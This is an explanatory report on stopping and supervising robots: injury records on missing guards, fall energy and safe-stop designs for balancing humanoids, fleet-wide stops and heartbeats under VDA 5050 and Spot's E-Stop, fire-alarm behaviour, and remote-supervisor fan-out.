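None of these studies compares how often safeguards were broken with how often they were missing, bypassed or out of reach. The closest figures on missing guards come from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,076 injury claims. The robot had no cage in 31% of the claims and had one in 14%, while the other 55% didn't contain enough information to tell. The 31% may include robots that had other protection, such as a scanner.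 Many of the injuries also had nothing to do with stopping a robot, including about a fifth that came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts.

As an example of a stop being "out of reach", one of the Ohio claims involved a worker who reached underneath an automated guided vehicle for its safety switch. The wheel moved and ran over the worker's hand. The claims don't show how common this is.

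There are occasional reports of broken safeguards. ISHN's *How dangerous are robotics to workplace safety really* describes a lawsuit alleging that several safety mechanisms failed before a robot entered a woman's work area. Her colleagues found her only afterwards, so it may never be clear what went wrong.

Accident records can't confirm the failure rates calculated above, because they don't include how many hours the robots ran or how many times a stop worked. They also leave out broken stops that no one needed to use. If the world's 5 million industrial robots all had the failure rate and hours in the fleet example, 15,000 stops would fail every year, and almost none of them would appear in an injury report. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* reports that US injury data have no standard codes for robots and lack detail on how the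 incidents happened.

The records also mostly cover fixed arms, so they are a poor guide to fleets of mobile robots. Mobile robots were involved in only 7 of Layne's 41 deaths and 6% of the Ohio claims. But they caused 23 of the 77 accidents in Sanders and colleagues' *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), which covers severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. The injuries from mobile robots were mainly broken legs and feet. The study recommends guards, as well as collision avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, neither of which depends on someone pressing a button.

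For fixed industrial robots, Layne recommends keeping people out of the guarded area and enforcing complete shutdown and lockout during non-routine work. This only works if staff follow the procedure. If locking out a robot takes fifteen minutes and pulling out a jammed box takes twenty seconds, some people will reach in without locking it out. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 therefore requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function and to consider early whether the function will be practical in everyday use.

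## Can a robot that has to balance be switched off safely?

A two-legged humanoid is safe to switch off only once it is sitting, kneeling or lying down. Some makers say their robots can lower themselves safely, but nobody has shown that this works as dependably as cutting the power to a warehouse carrier.

### The energy of a fall

A standing robot holds energy because most of its weight is well above the floor. If it falls, it releases

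energy = m × g × h

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and h is how far its centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, that is

70 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 480 joules

A 70 kg robot that falls over can hit the ground with 480 joules of energy, about as much as a 10 kg toolbox dropped from almost 5 metres. The same robot walking at 1 metre per second has only 35 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 70 × 1²). Cutting its power to prevent a collision may therefore cause a fall with about 14 times as much energy as the robot had while walking.

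The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the final report of a study group at the engineers' association IEEE. With the same drop, it would release about 450 joules. Digit 5, which Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 128.8 kg according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026), so it would release about 880 joules. Its maximum load of 22.7 kg, held one metre up, would add 220 joules.

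The way a robot falls determines how much of this energy reaches a bystander. A stiff robot topples like a pole. A uniform pole 1.7 metres tall that starts three degrees off vertical takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the floor, and its top lands at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A robot with limp joints crumples, which keeps more of its weight near its feet, but the direction of its fall is unpredictable.

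Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Mint) that they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is only mildly reassuring, because there are still few humanoids and some of the busiest have worked behind barriers.

### Why cutting the power is not enough

A carrier stays put without power, while a balancing robot falls. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this difference the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

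Locking a standing robot's joints doesn't ensure that it stays upright. The robot balances by making small corrections all the time, much as a person does at the ankles, and it can't make them with its joints locked. Prather and Keller therefore advise treating a locked pose as unstable, even with every joint braked.

The gap also makes it hard to follow the rules, which require an emergency stop to end with the power off. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare a stop in which the robot keeps standing to category 1. But the robot needs power for as long as it stands, so category 2 fits better. The only clear way for a humanoid to comply is to get down before the power goes off.

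Siemens, where Ding and colleagues work, publishes a worked example of a conventional emergency stop. The button, the safety controller and the two switches that cut the power have a combined dangerous failure rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in 136 million hours. In the researchers' humanoid cell, a radio link, an ordinary computer and the robot's balance software replace the two switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for these replacements, so the whole stop has no performance level, however good the button and the controller are.

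### The alternatives

Designers can try to keep the robot from falling, make the fall less harmful or keep people away from the robot. The table shows what each approach needs and what is likely to happen if the fault is in the robot itself.

| Approach | What must still work | Battery fails | Leg joint fails | Balance software fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay standing | Power, legs, sensors and balance software, for as long as the robot stands | It falls | It may fall | It falls |
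| Sit or kneel, then cut power | The same parts, for a few seconds | It falls, unless a reserve supply takes over | A stuck knee or hip may keep it from getting down | It falls, unless a separate program can lower it |
| Controlled collapse | Fault detection and most of the joints | The joints may still slow the fall, but nothing steers it | It may topple to one side | A separate program could still start the collapse |
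| Larger clear zone | Detection of people, before the fault occurs | It falls into empty space | Same | Same |
| Wheeled base | Brakes and a wide, heavy base | It stays upright | No leg joints to fail | No balance software to fail |
| Barriers | Walls and a gate lock | It falls inside the barriers | Same | Same |

### Stopping on two feet

A robot with both feet on the ground can stop quickly. In mid-step it has to put the other foot down first, and in the right place. In the simplest model of walking, the foot has to land ahead of the centre of mass by

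distance = v × √(h ÷ g)

where v is the walking speed and h is the height of the centre of mass. At 1 metre per second and a height of 0.9 metres, this is 0.3 metres, and at twice the speed it is 0.6. If a box is in the way or the leg can't reach that far, the robot needs more steps or falls. Braking too hard can also tip the robot over, so the shortest stop isn't always the safest one.

Ding and colleagues tested a standing stop on a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, while it moved small cubes around a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. They interrupted its connection to the safety controller in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

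Siemens sells safety equipment but does not make the robot, so this is better evidence than a maker's demonstration. But the test was very small. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about one in five. Showing that the robot falls in fewer than one stop in 1,000 would take about 3,000 stops in a row without a fall. The researchers also tested only a lost connection, which leaves the battery, joints and balance software intact.

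The stop is also slow. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response with a working connection at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of which is the robot's own stopping time. In that time, a person can walk more than the length of the cell's shorter side.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which shares three authors with the Siemens paper, trains a neural network to estimate whether the robot could still stop without falling. The robot can then intervene while a safe stop is still possible. The researchers demonstrated this on a real G1.

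*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a choice between stopping upright and falling in a controlled way, since forcing an upright stop during a fast run can be worse than a controlled fall. In simulation, the system stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions unlike those used in training, and failed from about one in 28. Many of these positions were probably harder than those in ordinary factory work, so the result doesn't predict the failure rate in a real workplace, but it is far below the reliability safety engineers expect of a stop.

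### Sitting or kneeling first

A robot can remove most of the energy from a fall by lowering itself before the power goes off. If the 70 kg robot lowers its centre of mass by 0.4 metres, about 200 of its 480 joules remain. If it can hold that posture without power, it doesn't fall.

A dead battery is the hardest case, but a reserve supply could be small. If the legs and computers need 1 kilowatt for three seconds, the reserve would have to store 3,000 joules, less than a tenth of what a phone battery holds. It would also have to deliver this power quickly, through wiring that the original fault hasn't damaged.

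Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company developed Digit's stop system. By its third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new risk, because a communication problem could make the robot fall. Later versions carry the safety controller on board and make a category 1 stop, even if the connection is lost.

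Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that this controller provides safety functions at performance level d. That grade doesn't measure how often the legs and the balance software will complete the stop. Agility kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers, and in 2025 Melonee Wise, then its product chief, told a trade audience that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots" (Tech Briefs, 2025). By "cooperatively safe" she meant able to work in the same place as people without touching the same objects.

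Agility says that Digit 5 moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance, and can sit down if they come very close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

With this approach, the robot gets down while everything still works, so it has little distance left to fall if the battery fails a minute later. But it has to notice a person and get down before they reach it, and someone who appears two metres away and walks towards it arrives in about 1.25 seconds. Sitting also doesn't help if a leg fails while the robot is walking.

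So far the evidence comes from Agility itself. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* quotes the company's technology chief on a safety case that Agility is still building. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but the earlier models had to work behind barriers. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, this would show only that such failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours, while level d requires that they happen no more than once in a million hours.

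### Collapsing on purpose

A robot that can't sit down may still be able to control how it falls. The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot called 4NE1 that weighs about 80 kg. The company's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee stops responding, for example, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building, as Mint reports. Reger's account is not a test result.

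Collapsing in this way keeps the robot from landing on someone two metres away, but it doesn't reduce the energy of the fall. In a drop of 0.7 metres, the robot's joints, its frame and the floor still have to absorb about 550 joules. A limp knee may help the robot fold up, but a locked knee keeps the leg rigid, and the robot may tip over sideways.

A legged robot can slow its fall somewhat without a battery. If a motor drive connects the motor's windings to each other, the motor resists being turned, so the joints give way slowly. This is one of the few safety measures on a legged robot that can still work after a complete loss of power, though nothing then controls which way the robot falls.

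The RBQ, a four-legged robot from the Korean maker Rainbow Robotics, can be stopped with a red button on its back or an emergency button in the app. According to the manual's *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the red button puts all joints into "High Damping", in which they resist movement but no longer follow commands, and the robot may sink to the floor. The app button cuts the power to all the motors.

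After that, the legs don't lock, and the manual warns that the robot can slide, roll or fall on slopes, stairs and slippery floors. Users should assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground and approach the robot only from a safe direction. The company also advises against using the red button for everyday stops, because repeated use can make the robot unstable. This advice is hard to reconcile with the idea behind ISO 13850 that nobody should need to weigh the consequences before pressing an emergency stop.

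### Room to fall, wheels and walls

A clear zone keeps people out of the area where the robot may fall. Prather and Keller illustrate the idea, without recommending a rule, with a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, extended in the direction the robot is moving. For a robot 1.8 metres tall, this zone would cover about 10 square metres before it is extended, and the robot could reach further with its arms raised.

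When someone enters the zone, the robot would put both feet on the ground and stay almost still, ideally positioned so that it would fall away from the person. The person then depends on the robot staying upright, so the zone fully protects people only while they are outside it. The zone also interferes with tasks such as handing over a tool.

A robot on a wheeled base stays upright without power if the base is wide and heavy enough. Dexmate, a company in California, puts the battery and electronics of its two-armed robots into the base. Any robot with long arms can still tip over, so the co-founder's claim to the Wall Street Journal that Dexmate's robot "will not fall" is too strong. If the base weighs 100 kg and its centre of mass is 0.3 metres inside the edge, a 20 kg load tips it over once the load is more than 1.5 metres beyond that edge, or sooner if the arm itself is heavy. Wheels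 also can't climb stairs, and some wheeled robots balance on two wheels and fall without power, as humanoids do.

Barriers are the only approach in the table with a long record in industry, and they work no matter what has failed inside the robot, but they take up a lot of space. Agility's business chief, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs plexiglass walls of "10-by-20", according to Claims Journal. If he meant feet, each cell would take up about 19 square metres, and 150 cells would take up about 2,800 square metres. Technicians still have to go inside to clear jams, so the gate should stay locked until the robot is down and its power is off.

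### What the IEEE study group found

Prather and Keller say stability is the main obstacle to using humanoids near people. Their group found no published test method for how well a humanoid keeps its balance, so each maker has to use its own methods to prove that its robot is safe enough.

The group also doubts that performance levels are an adequate measure, because they are based on failures per hour and a humanoid can fall without any part failing, for instance when someone bumps into it. The group suggests measuring how often the robot succeeds at specific tasks, as engineers do for self-driving cars. Testers would push a standing robot, make it walk on uneven ground with a load, or knock it over deliberately and measure the impact. However, nobody has shown that a robot that passes such tests will also stay upright in a real workplace.

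The report includes a draft scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- **Level 0:** All power goes off at once.
- **Level 1:** Brakes take energy out of the movement.
- **Level 2:** The robot curls up to take less space, whatever is around it.
- **Level 3:** The robot checks its surroundings and chooses the safest way to get down. At level 3-1 it can do this even after losing its main power supply.
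- **Level 4:** The robot always moves in such a way that a sudden loss of power would not endanger anyone nearby.

On this scale, the RBQ's app button is at level 0 and its red button is roughly at level 1. Neura's collapse resembles level 2. Digit 5's sitting is closest to level 3, although it is triggered by a nearby person rather than a fault. The scale ranks what a robot can do, not how often it succeeds. The higher levels also need more software, which makes them harder to verify than a switch.

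### The coming standard

The existing standards leave balancing robots out. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes them and that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, doesn't apply in industrial settings.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Work on it began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. By mid-2026, ISO had sent a committee draft to committee members for comment. In September 2026, the committee was still reviewing it, with a vote by member countries to follow, TecnoAndroid reports. ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028.

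Robot makers are closely involved in the work. In 2025 the leaders of the American delegation included Kevin Reese of Agility, the project leader, and Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, according to Tech Briefs. Makers know best how their robots fall, but they have an interest in rules that their own products can meet.

Agility plans to give its first customers access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, at least a year before the standard is likely to appear if ISO keeps to its timetable. Until the standard is published, buyers will have to judge the maker's evidence themselves. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely by remote. A second part, on installing the robots in a workplace, is still to come, and neither part would cover a humanoid in a home.

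## Can a whole fleet be stopped at once?

An operator can send a stop command to a whole fleet within seconds, but can't count on every robot receiving it. A more dependable design lets each robot move only while it keeps receiving a signal, so it stops by itself when the signal ends. That design still doesn't determine where the robots should stop, which matters a great deal in a fire.

### A pause, a wireless stop and a closed zone

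The fleet manager can send every robot an ordinary pause command. This is the gentlest method and the easiest to undo, but a fault in the fleet manager, the network or a robot's main software can leave robots moving.

A safety-rated wireless stop also travels by radio, but it goes to the robot's safety controller, so it still works if the planner has frozen. People can rely on it only if the whole chain from the button to the brakes has a performance level. The humanoid stop that Ding and colleagues tested does not have one.

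Cutting the power to a zone stops fixed arms, which run on the building's supply, but not carriers, which have their own batteries. The equivalent for carriers is a locked gate or lowered barrier, which keeps them out of the zone whatever the fleet manager does. A zone that exists only on the fleet manager's map doesn't give the same protection.

Anyone who works among stopped carriers should rely on a physical barrier and lock out the carriers inside it. A safety-rated wireless stop is good enough for halting a robot before it reaches someone. A pause is for managing traffic, and nobody's safety should depend on it.

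The larger the fleet, the less likely any method is to stop every robot. If each robot responds to a pause command 99.9% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all 1,000 robots in a fleet stop is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a rated stop, that chance rises to about 88%, using the failure rate calculated earlier, where one press in 8,000 has no effect. Someone therefore always has to check which robots have stopped.

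### No signal, no movement

An ordinary remote stop works only if a message gets through when something has gone wrong. With a heartbeat, a transmitter instead sends a short message at fixed intervals, and the robot may move only while valid messages keep arriving. Pressing the stop button ends the messages or changes their content. The robot also stops if the radio fails or the transmitter's battery dies, because either failure ends the messages.

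The messages also have to be recent. A message delayed three seconds by the network doesn't prove that the link works now, so designers number or time-stamp the messages and the robot ignores old ones.

The longest gap that the robot tolerates is its time-out. Take the carrier from the earlier example, which drives at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs 1.0 metre to brake, and give it a time-out of 0.5 seconds. If the link fails just after a valid message, the carrier travels

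2 × (0.5 + 0.1) + 1.0 = 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 metres

This is 1 metre more than after a press of the button on its housing.

A shorter time-out reduces the distance but causes more needless stops, because radio links often lose messages. Suppose the transmitter sends ten messages a second, 1% are lost at random, and 1,000 carriers each run 20 hours a day. The fleet should then receive 720 million messages a day. With a time-out of 0.3 seconds, a carrier stops when three messages in a row go missing, which happens about 720 times a day across the fleet (720 million × 0.01³).

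| Time-out | Messages lost in a row | Stopping distance | Needless stops in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2 | 1.6 m | about 72,000 a day |
| 0.3 s | 3 | 1.8 m | about 720 a day |
| 0.4 s | 4 | 2.0 m | about 7 a day |
| 0.5 s | 5 | 2.2 m | about 1 in two weeks |
| 1.0 s | 10 | 3.2 m | practically none |

Real networks perform worse because lost messages come in clusters. A carrier that passes behind a steel rack or switches to another access point may receive nothing for 0.8 seconds. If that happened to each carrier once a day, the fleet would have 1,000 needless stops a day at every time-out in the table except the longest. Corpuz and Bogle treat unreliable Wi-Fi as a normal condition for Agility's robots and point out that movement makes an unstable network worse.

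Some machines need much shorter time-outs than a carrier. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes portable control panels that send a message every 4 to 8 milliseconds. The machine typically stops if no message arrives for 30 milliseconds. Some applications allow only 10 milliseconds, so a single lost message can stop the machine.

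Newer tests suggest that wireless stops can be fast enough for mobile robots. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024) reports tests of a laboratory system with a private 5G network, a wireless emergency stop and a light barrier. More than 99% of the stop signals took effect within 99 milliseconds. The slowest took 113.5 milliseconds, during which the carrier would travel 23 cm. The guaranteed limit still has to come from the time-out, because a later signal could be slower than any in the test. Ding and colleagues measured 30 to 39 milliseconds for their Wi-Fi link but had to allow for up to 192 in their calculations.

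A heartbeat also means that the whole fleet stops whenever the transmitter fails. A technician who restarts the transmitter mid-shift will halt every robot that depends on it. An intruder could try to stop the fleet by making the transmitter fail.

### Spot's check-ins

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a heartbeat for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. A program on a tablet or another computer registers with the robot as an "endpoint" and must then check in before its time-out expires. The robot sends a new number at each check-in, and the endpoint must return the correct answer to it at the next one. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer, so a program that has crashed and keeps repeating its last message can't keep the robot running.

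With each check-in, the endpoint also sends a stop level. CUT switches off the motors' power immediately. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to stop and sit down first, which helps if the robot would otherwise collapse. NONE allows the motors to have power. Spot's motors can run only while every endpoint checks in on time and sends NONE, so any one of several supervisors can stop the robot, but a bad connection to any one of them also stops it.

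How much protection this gives depends on the settings. The robot's firmware, its low-level built-in software, checks the connection to one endpoint. Even that endpoint can have a time-out of up to 65,530 seconds, so the robot could go about 18 hours without a heartbeat before it had to stop. Since version 3.3 of the software, Spot can also run without any endpoint.

A newer function lets users set a sequence of reactions to a lost connection. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, Spot records the event after 10 seconds, starts walking back by itself after 15, switches off its motors after 25 and shuts down after 60. It walks for ten seconds while no operator can reach it. That can be sensible for an inspection robot in an empty tunnel, where walking back may restore the connection, but it would be a poor choice in a crowded aisle.

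Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes the check-in system as a software stop. Spot also has a physical button at the rear of its body that cuts power to the motors, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. Someone standing next to the robot should use the button.

### What VDA 5050 can and can't stop

VDA 5050, the message format for mixed fleets, has a pause but no emergency stop. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) contains version 3.0.0 of the format. IFL, the KIT institute that leads the technical work, lists that version as the current release in *What is the VDA 5050?* VDA excludes safety requirements from the format and rules out using it as a safety standard.

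Every robot must support the commands startPause and stopPause. On startPause, the robot stops driving without continuing to the next point on its route. It also interrupts actions that can be paused, but other actions continue, so part of the robot may still be moving. The robot keeps its order and resumes it on stopPause.

The commands pass through a broker, a server that distributes messages between the fleet manager and the robots. Delivery is "best effort", meaning the broker doesn't confirm that a command has arrived. The fleet manager therefore has to wait for each robot to report that it has paused, and repeat the command to those that haven't. A repeated command has no further effect on a robot that has already paused.

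Each robot also reports whether an emergency stop is active. MANUAL means that someone has to acknowledge the stop at the robot, and REMOTE means that the stop covers the whole facility and staff acknowledge it from elsewhere. This field only reports a stop, and none of the predefined commands triggers one, so a site that wants an emergency stop for all its robots has to build a separate channel. The shutdown command can't be used instead, because a robot accepts it only when idle.

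The format lets a site set a button on the robot to trigger an ordinary pause, which the fleet manager can end with stopPause. A worker who mistakes this button for an emergency stop may be standing in front of a robot that can restart at any moment.

A robot that loses its connection to the broker also keeps driving until it reaches the last point the fleet manager released. If that point is 20 metres ahead, a robot moving at 2 m/s keeps going for about ten seconds. Releasing shorter stretches limits this, but then the robot has to brake whenever the next release arrives late. Setting the time-out of a heartbeat involves the same trade-off.

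### Robots that nobody can reach

The broker alerts the fleet manager when a robot drops off the network, but the alert doesn't show whether the robot is still moving. The fleet manager should therefore treat every place the robot could have reached as occupied. VDA has a similar rule for zones that robots need permission to enter. After withdrawing a permission, the fleet manager must treat it as still valid until the robot confirms the withdrawal.

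Corpuz and Bogle recommend "explicit unknown states", which means showing a missing robot as unknown rather than leaving its last position on the screen. Ceiling cameras might help find it, and NVIDIA (2026) has announced a safety system that uses external cameras to control how robots behave on a site. If a robot's radio has failed, however, a camera can locate it but not stop it.

Robots often lose contact in lifts, because the metal cabin can block the signal. A robot that stops in the doorway also blocks the lift. *Preventing rotation in lift and use docking to enter and exit* is a discussion among users of Open-RMF, free software that coordinates robots from different makers with lifts and doors. A developer in the discussion advises discarding all new commands while a robot is offline. When the robot reconnects, the fleet software should get its current position and make a new plan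 if any command came in meanwhile. The developer calls this tricky to implement correctly.

VDA 5050 lets a site choose what a robot does when it loses its permission inside a zone: STOP, CONTINUE or EVACUATE. The default is STOP. CONTINUE would suit a lift doorway, and EVACUATE would suit the corridor in front of a fire exit. Some robots can't process zones, so the fleet manager has to check what each one supports.

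### When the fire alarm goes off

Stopping every robot when a fire alarm sounds keeps them from hitting people who are leaving, but it may leave some of them standing on the escape routes. Moving them off the routes first means driving heavy machines among hurrying people. At a cautious 0.3 m/s, a carrier needs more than a minute to travel 20 metres, and the fire could disable the network before it finishes.

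*In case of fire*, guidance from MiR, a Danish maker of autonomous mobile robots, recommends including the robots in the site's contingency plan so that they don't stop in front of emergency exits, fire extinguishers or first-aid equipment. MiR's *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* describes a dealer's add-on that makes robots clear predefined zones when the alarm goes off, though MiR disclaims responsibility for the product.

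In Singapore, the government's technology agency has used Open-RMF for robots in public libraries. The *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* lists a test in which a robot parks in a designated safe spot during a fire alarm. The test involves only one robot, so it doesn't show what happens when thirty head for the same few spots. Emergency functions can also clash with ordinary work. The change log on ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, lists a fix for how Open-RMF's "emergency pullover" interacted with a robot finishing its task. A fault like that might go unnoticed until a real fire if operators don't run regular drills.

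A rule that robots never park or queue on escape routes is probably more reliable than clearing them out in an emergency. If the robots then stop where they are, they block little, even if the network is already down.

### Several makers in one hall

VDA 5050 can be used to send the same pause command to robots from every maker, but their emergency stops may remain separate. If a hall has robots from three makers, each with its own remote stop button, a worker who sees a robot driving towards a colleague has to work out which button stops it. The site can avoid this by connecting one facility-wide button to all three systems, which it then has to test with each of them.

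*Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and Doebbert, 2024) describes a portable stop button that switches from one production cell to the next as a worker moves through a factory. The worker doesn't have to run to a fixed button, but the machines the portable one stops change as the worker walks. This makes it harder to meet ISO's requirement of a clearly identifiable span of control. Near the boundary between two cells, the worker might stop the wrong machine.

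### Starting again

Restarting a fleet can take much longer than stopping it. If a worker must acknowledge the stop at each robot, and each takes one minute, a fleet of 1,000 takes one person almost 17 hours, or ten people an hour and 40 minutes. A remote reset takes seconds, but nobody has checked whether a person is kneeling behind a robot, so remote resets make sense only where staff or cameras can see the whole area.

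When a stopped fleet restarts, robots that block exits, lifts or junctions should move first. The rest can follow in small groups, starting at the open edge of a jam, where they have room to move. If the cause of the stop is still there, it will then affect ten robots instead of a thousand.

Old commands still in a queue are a more serious danger, since people may have walked onto the floor during the stop. *NavGPT-3* (2026), a design for robot navigation, attaches a version number to each permission to move. Withdrawing the permission raises the number, and the robot then rejects every command with the old one. The robot can move again only after the stop ends, the software updates its information about the surroundings, and the robot gets a new permission. VDA 5050 is less strict and lets a robot continue its old order after a pause.

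### Deciding in advance where each robot should end up

Someone who stops a whole fleet can't know what each robot is doing at that moment. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) therefore proposes that engineers define approved "exit states" beforehand for a robot to enter when it loses permission to act. A robot can lose permission with no fault or hazard present, for example because someone closes the area or withdraws the job, and stopping halfway through a movement can create a new risk. A carrier might stand still, while an arm holding a sheet of glass might first put it down on the nearest rack.

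*ARC-2* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing such systems, treats withdrawing a robot's permission and stopping its motors as separate decisions. For example, a robot that loses permission while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair could continue within tight limits, or finish the current step so that the patient has support again. For breaches of hard safety limits, the scheme still allows an immediate category 0 stop, whatever the robot is doing.

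An exit state is useful only if the robot keeps checking its permission during the task. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) tested this with a simulated excavator. The site closed 2.8 seconds after the order went out, when the excavator was about to dump its load. When the software checked permission only at the start, the excavator dropped 1.23 cubic metres into the closed site. When the software checked continuously, it detected the closure at its next control step and stopped the excavator, which dumped the load under a new permission after the site reopened. The simulation paused while the software calculated the stop, but a real excavator would have kept moving, so the test doesn't show that it would have stopped in time.

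The proposal's main weakness is the delay between the withdrawal and the exit state. During that time, a robot that is allowed to finish its step doesn't stop on command, and the software that decides when the step is finished may be the part that has failed. The safety controller therefore needs to enforce a time limit on each exit, such as ten seconds to put down a glass before the power goes off. The emergency stop has to bypass the exits.

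Exit states also take a lot of work to define, since five types of robot, loaded or empty, in four kinds of place make 40 combinations. Gill-Lakhowal notes that existing standards for machine states may cover some of them, but advises engineers to check. The suggested test is to withdraw permission at random moments, compare what the robot does with the approved exit, and record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. A test that always starts from the same spot could miss a carrier that stops correctly everywhere except under a closing fire door.

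## How many robots can one person supervise?

One person can supervise more than 100 robots if each robot needs help only about twice a day, for two minutes each time. People who have to direct the robots manage far fewer, roughly two to twelve in published experiments. Both figures assume that the robots need help at different times. If a fault leaves a whole fleet needing help at once, the last robot may wait for hours.

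### What the supervisor sees and can do

A remote supervisor typically has a map of the robots, a list of alarms and access to each robot's cameras. Nobody can watch hundreds of camera views at once, so robots in a large fleet have to request help. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a request goes to whichever trained agent is free. The agent answers, usually within seconds, and then waits for a request from another car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that these agents don't continuously monitor any vehicle.

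Much of the public information about this work comes from answers to US Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven developers of self-driving vehicles in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's staff can advise its driverless trucks but not steer them. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

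Motional's letter to Markey describes a typical case of remote assistance. A car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a remote agent details of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get round the blockage. The car then carries out the manoeuvre itself, but only if it finds the way clear.

Tesla gives its operators more control. According to Tesla's letter, they can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, reboot its systems or change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it by teleoperation at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Teleoperation takes one person's full attention, so a fleet that needs it often can't have many robots per supervisor. Teleoperating a robot in a home also lets a stranger see inside the home.

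*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can check for itself whether its path is clear, but if it asks for help because it can't interpret a scene, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

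### Too slow to prevent a collision

Suppose a distant person is watching the camera of the carrier from the earlier examples, which drives at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs 1.0 metre to brake. Motional's signals take about 0.3 seconds from the car to the agent and 0.08 seconds back. With the same delays, and one second for the person to notice the danger and react, the carrier travels

2 × (0.3 + 1 + 0.08 + 0.1) + 1.0 ≈ 4.0 metres

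A scanner on the carrier would stop it in 1.2 metres, 2.8 metres less than the person would need. A faster network wouldn't help much, because the person's reaction time accounts for 2 of those metres. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, reported typical one-way delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. With a 500-millisecond delay in each direction, the carrier would need 5.2 metres to stop.

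The calculation also assumes that someone is watching, but at Waymo nobody watches a car until it requests help. A remote worker therefore can't be the last safeguard against a collision.

Remote assistance tolerates delay much better than remote driving, because the robot either stands still or keeps driving itself while it waits. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. The main danger in remote assistance is that the robot acts on an answer based on an outdated picture. If a forklift has moved into the aisle since the supervisor approved a path, the robot has to detect it before setting off.

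### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the "fan-out". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the usual formula to Olsen and Goodrich (2003):

robots per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person then takes to help it. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the formula gives 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 robots. While one robot works alone, the person helps the other five in turn.

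Experiments with robots that need frequent direction give low numbers. In *Plan or not* (2014), participants guided a robot through a simulated rescue while solving puzzles, which measured how much attention the robot left them. The fan-out, or number of robots one person could handle, was 1.66, and it rose to 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. A single robot therefore took up about 60% of a person's time without planning and 43% with it.

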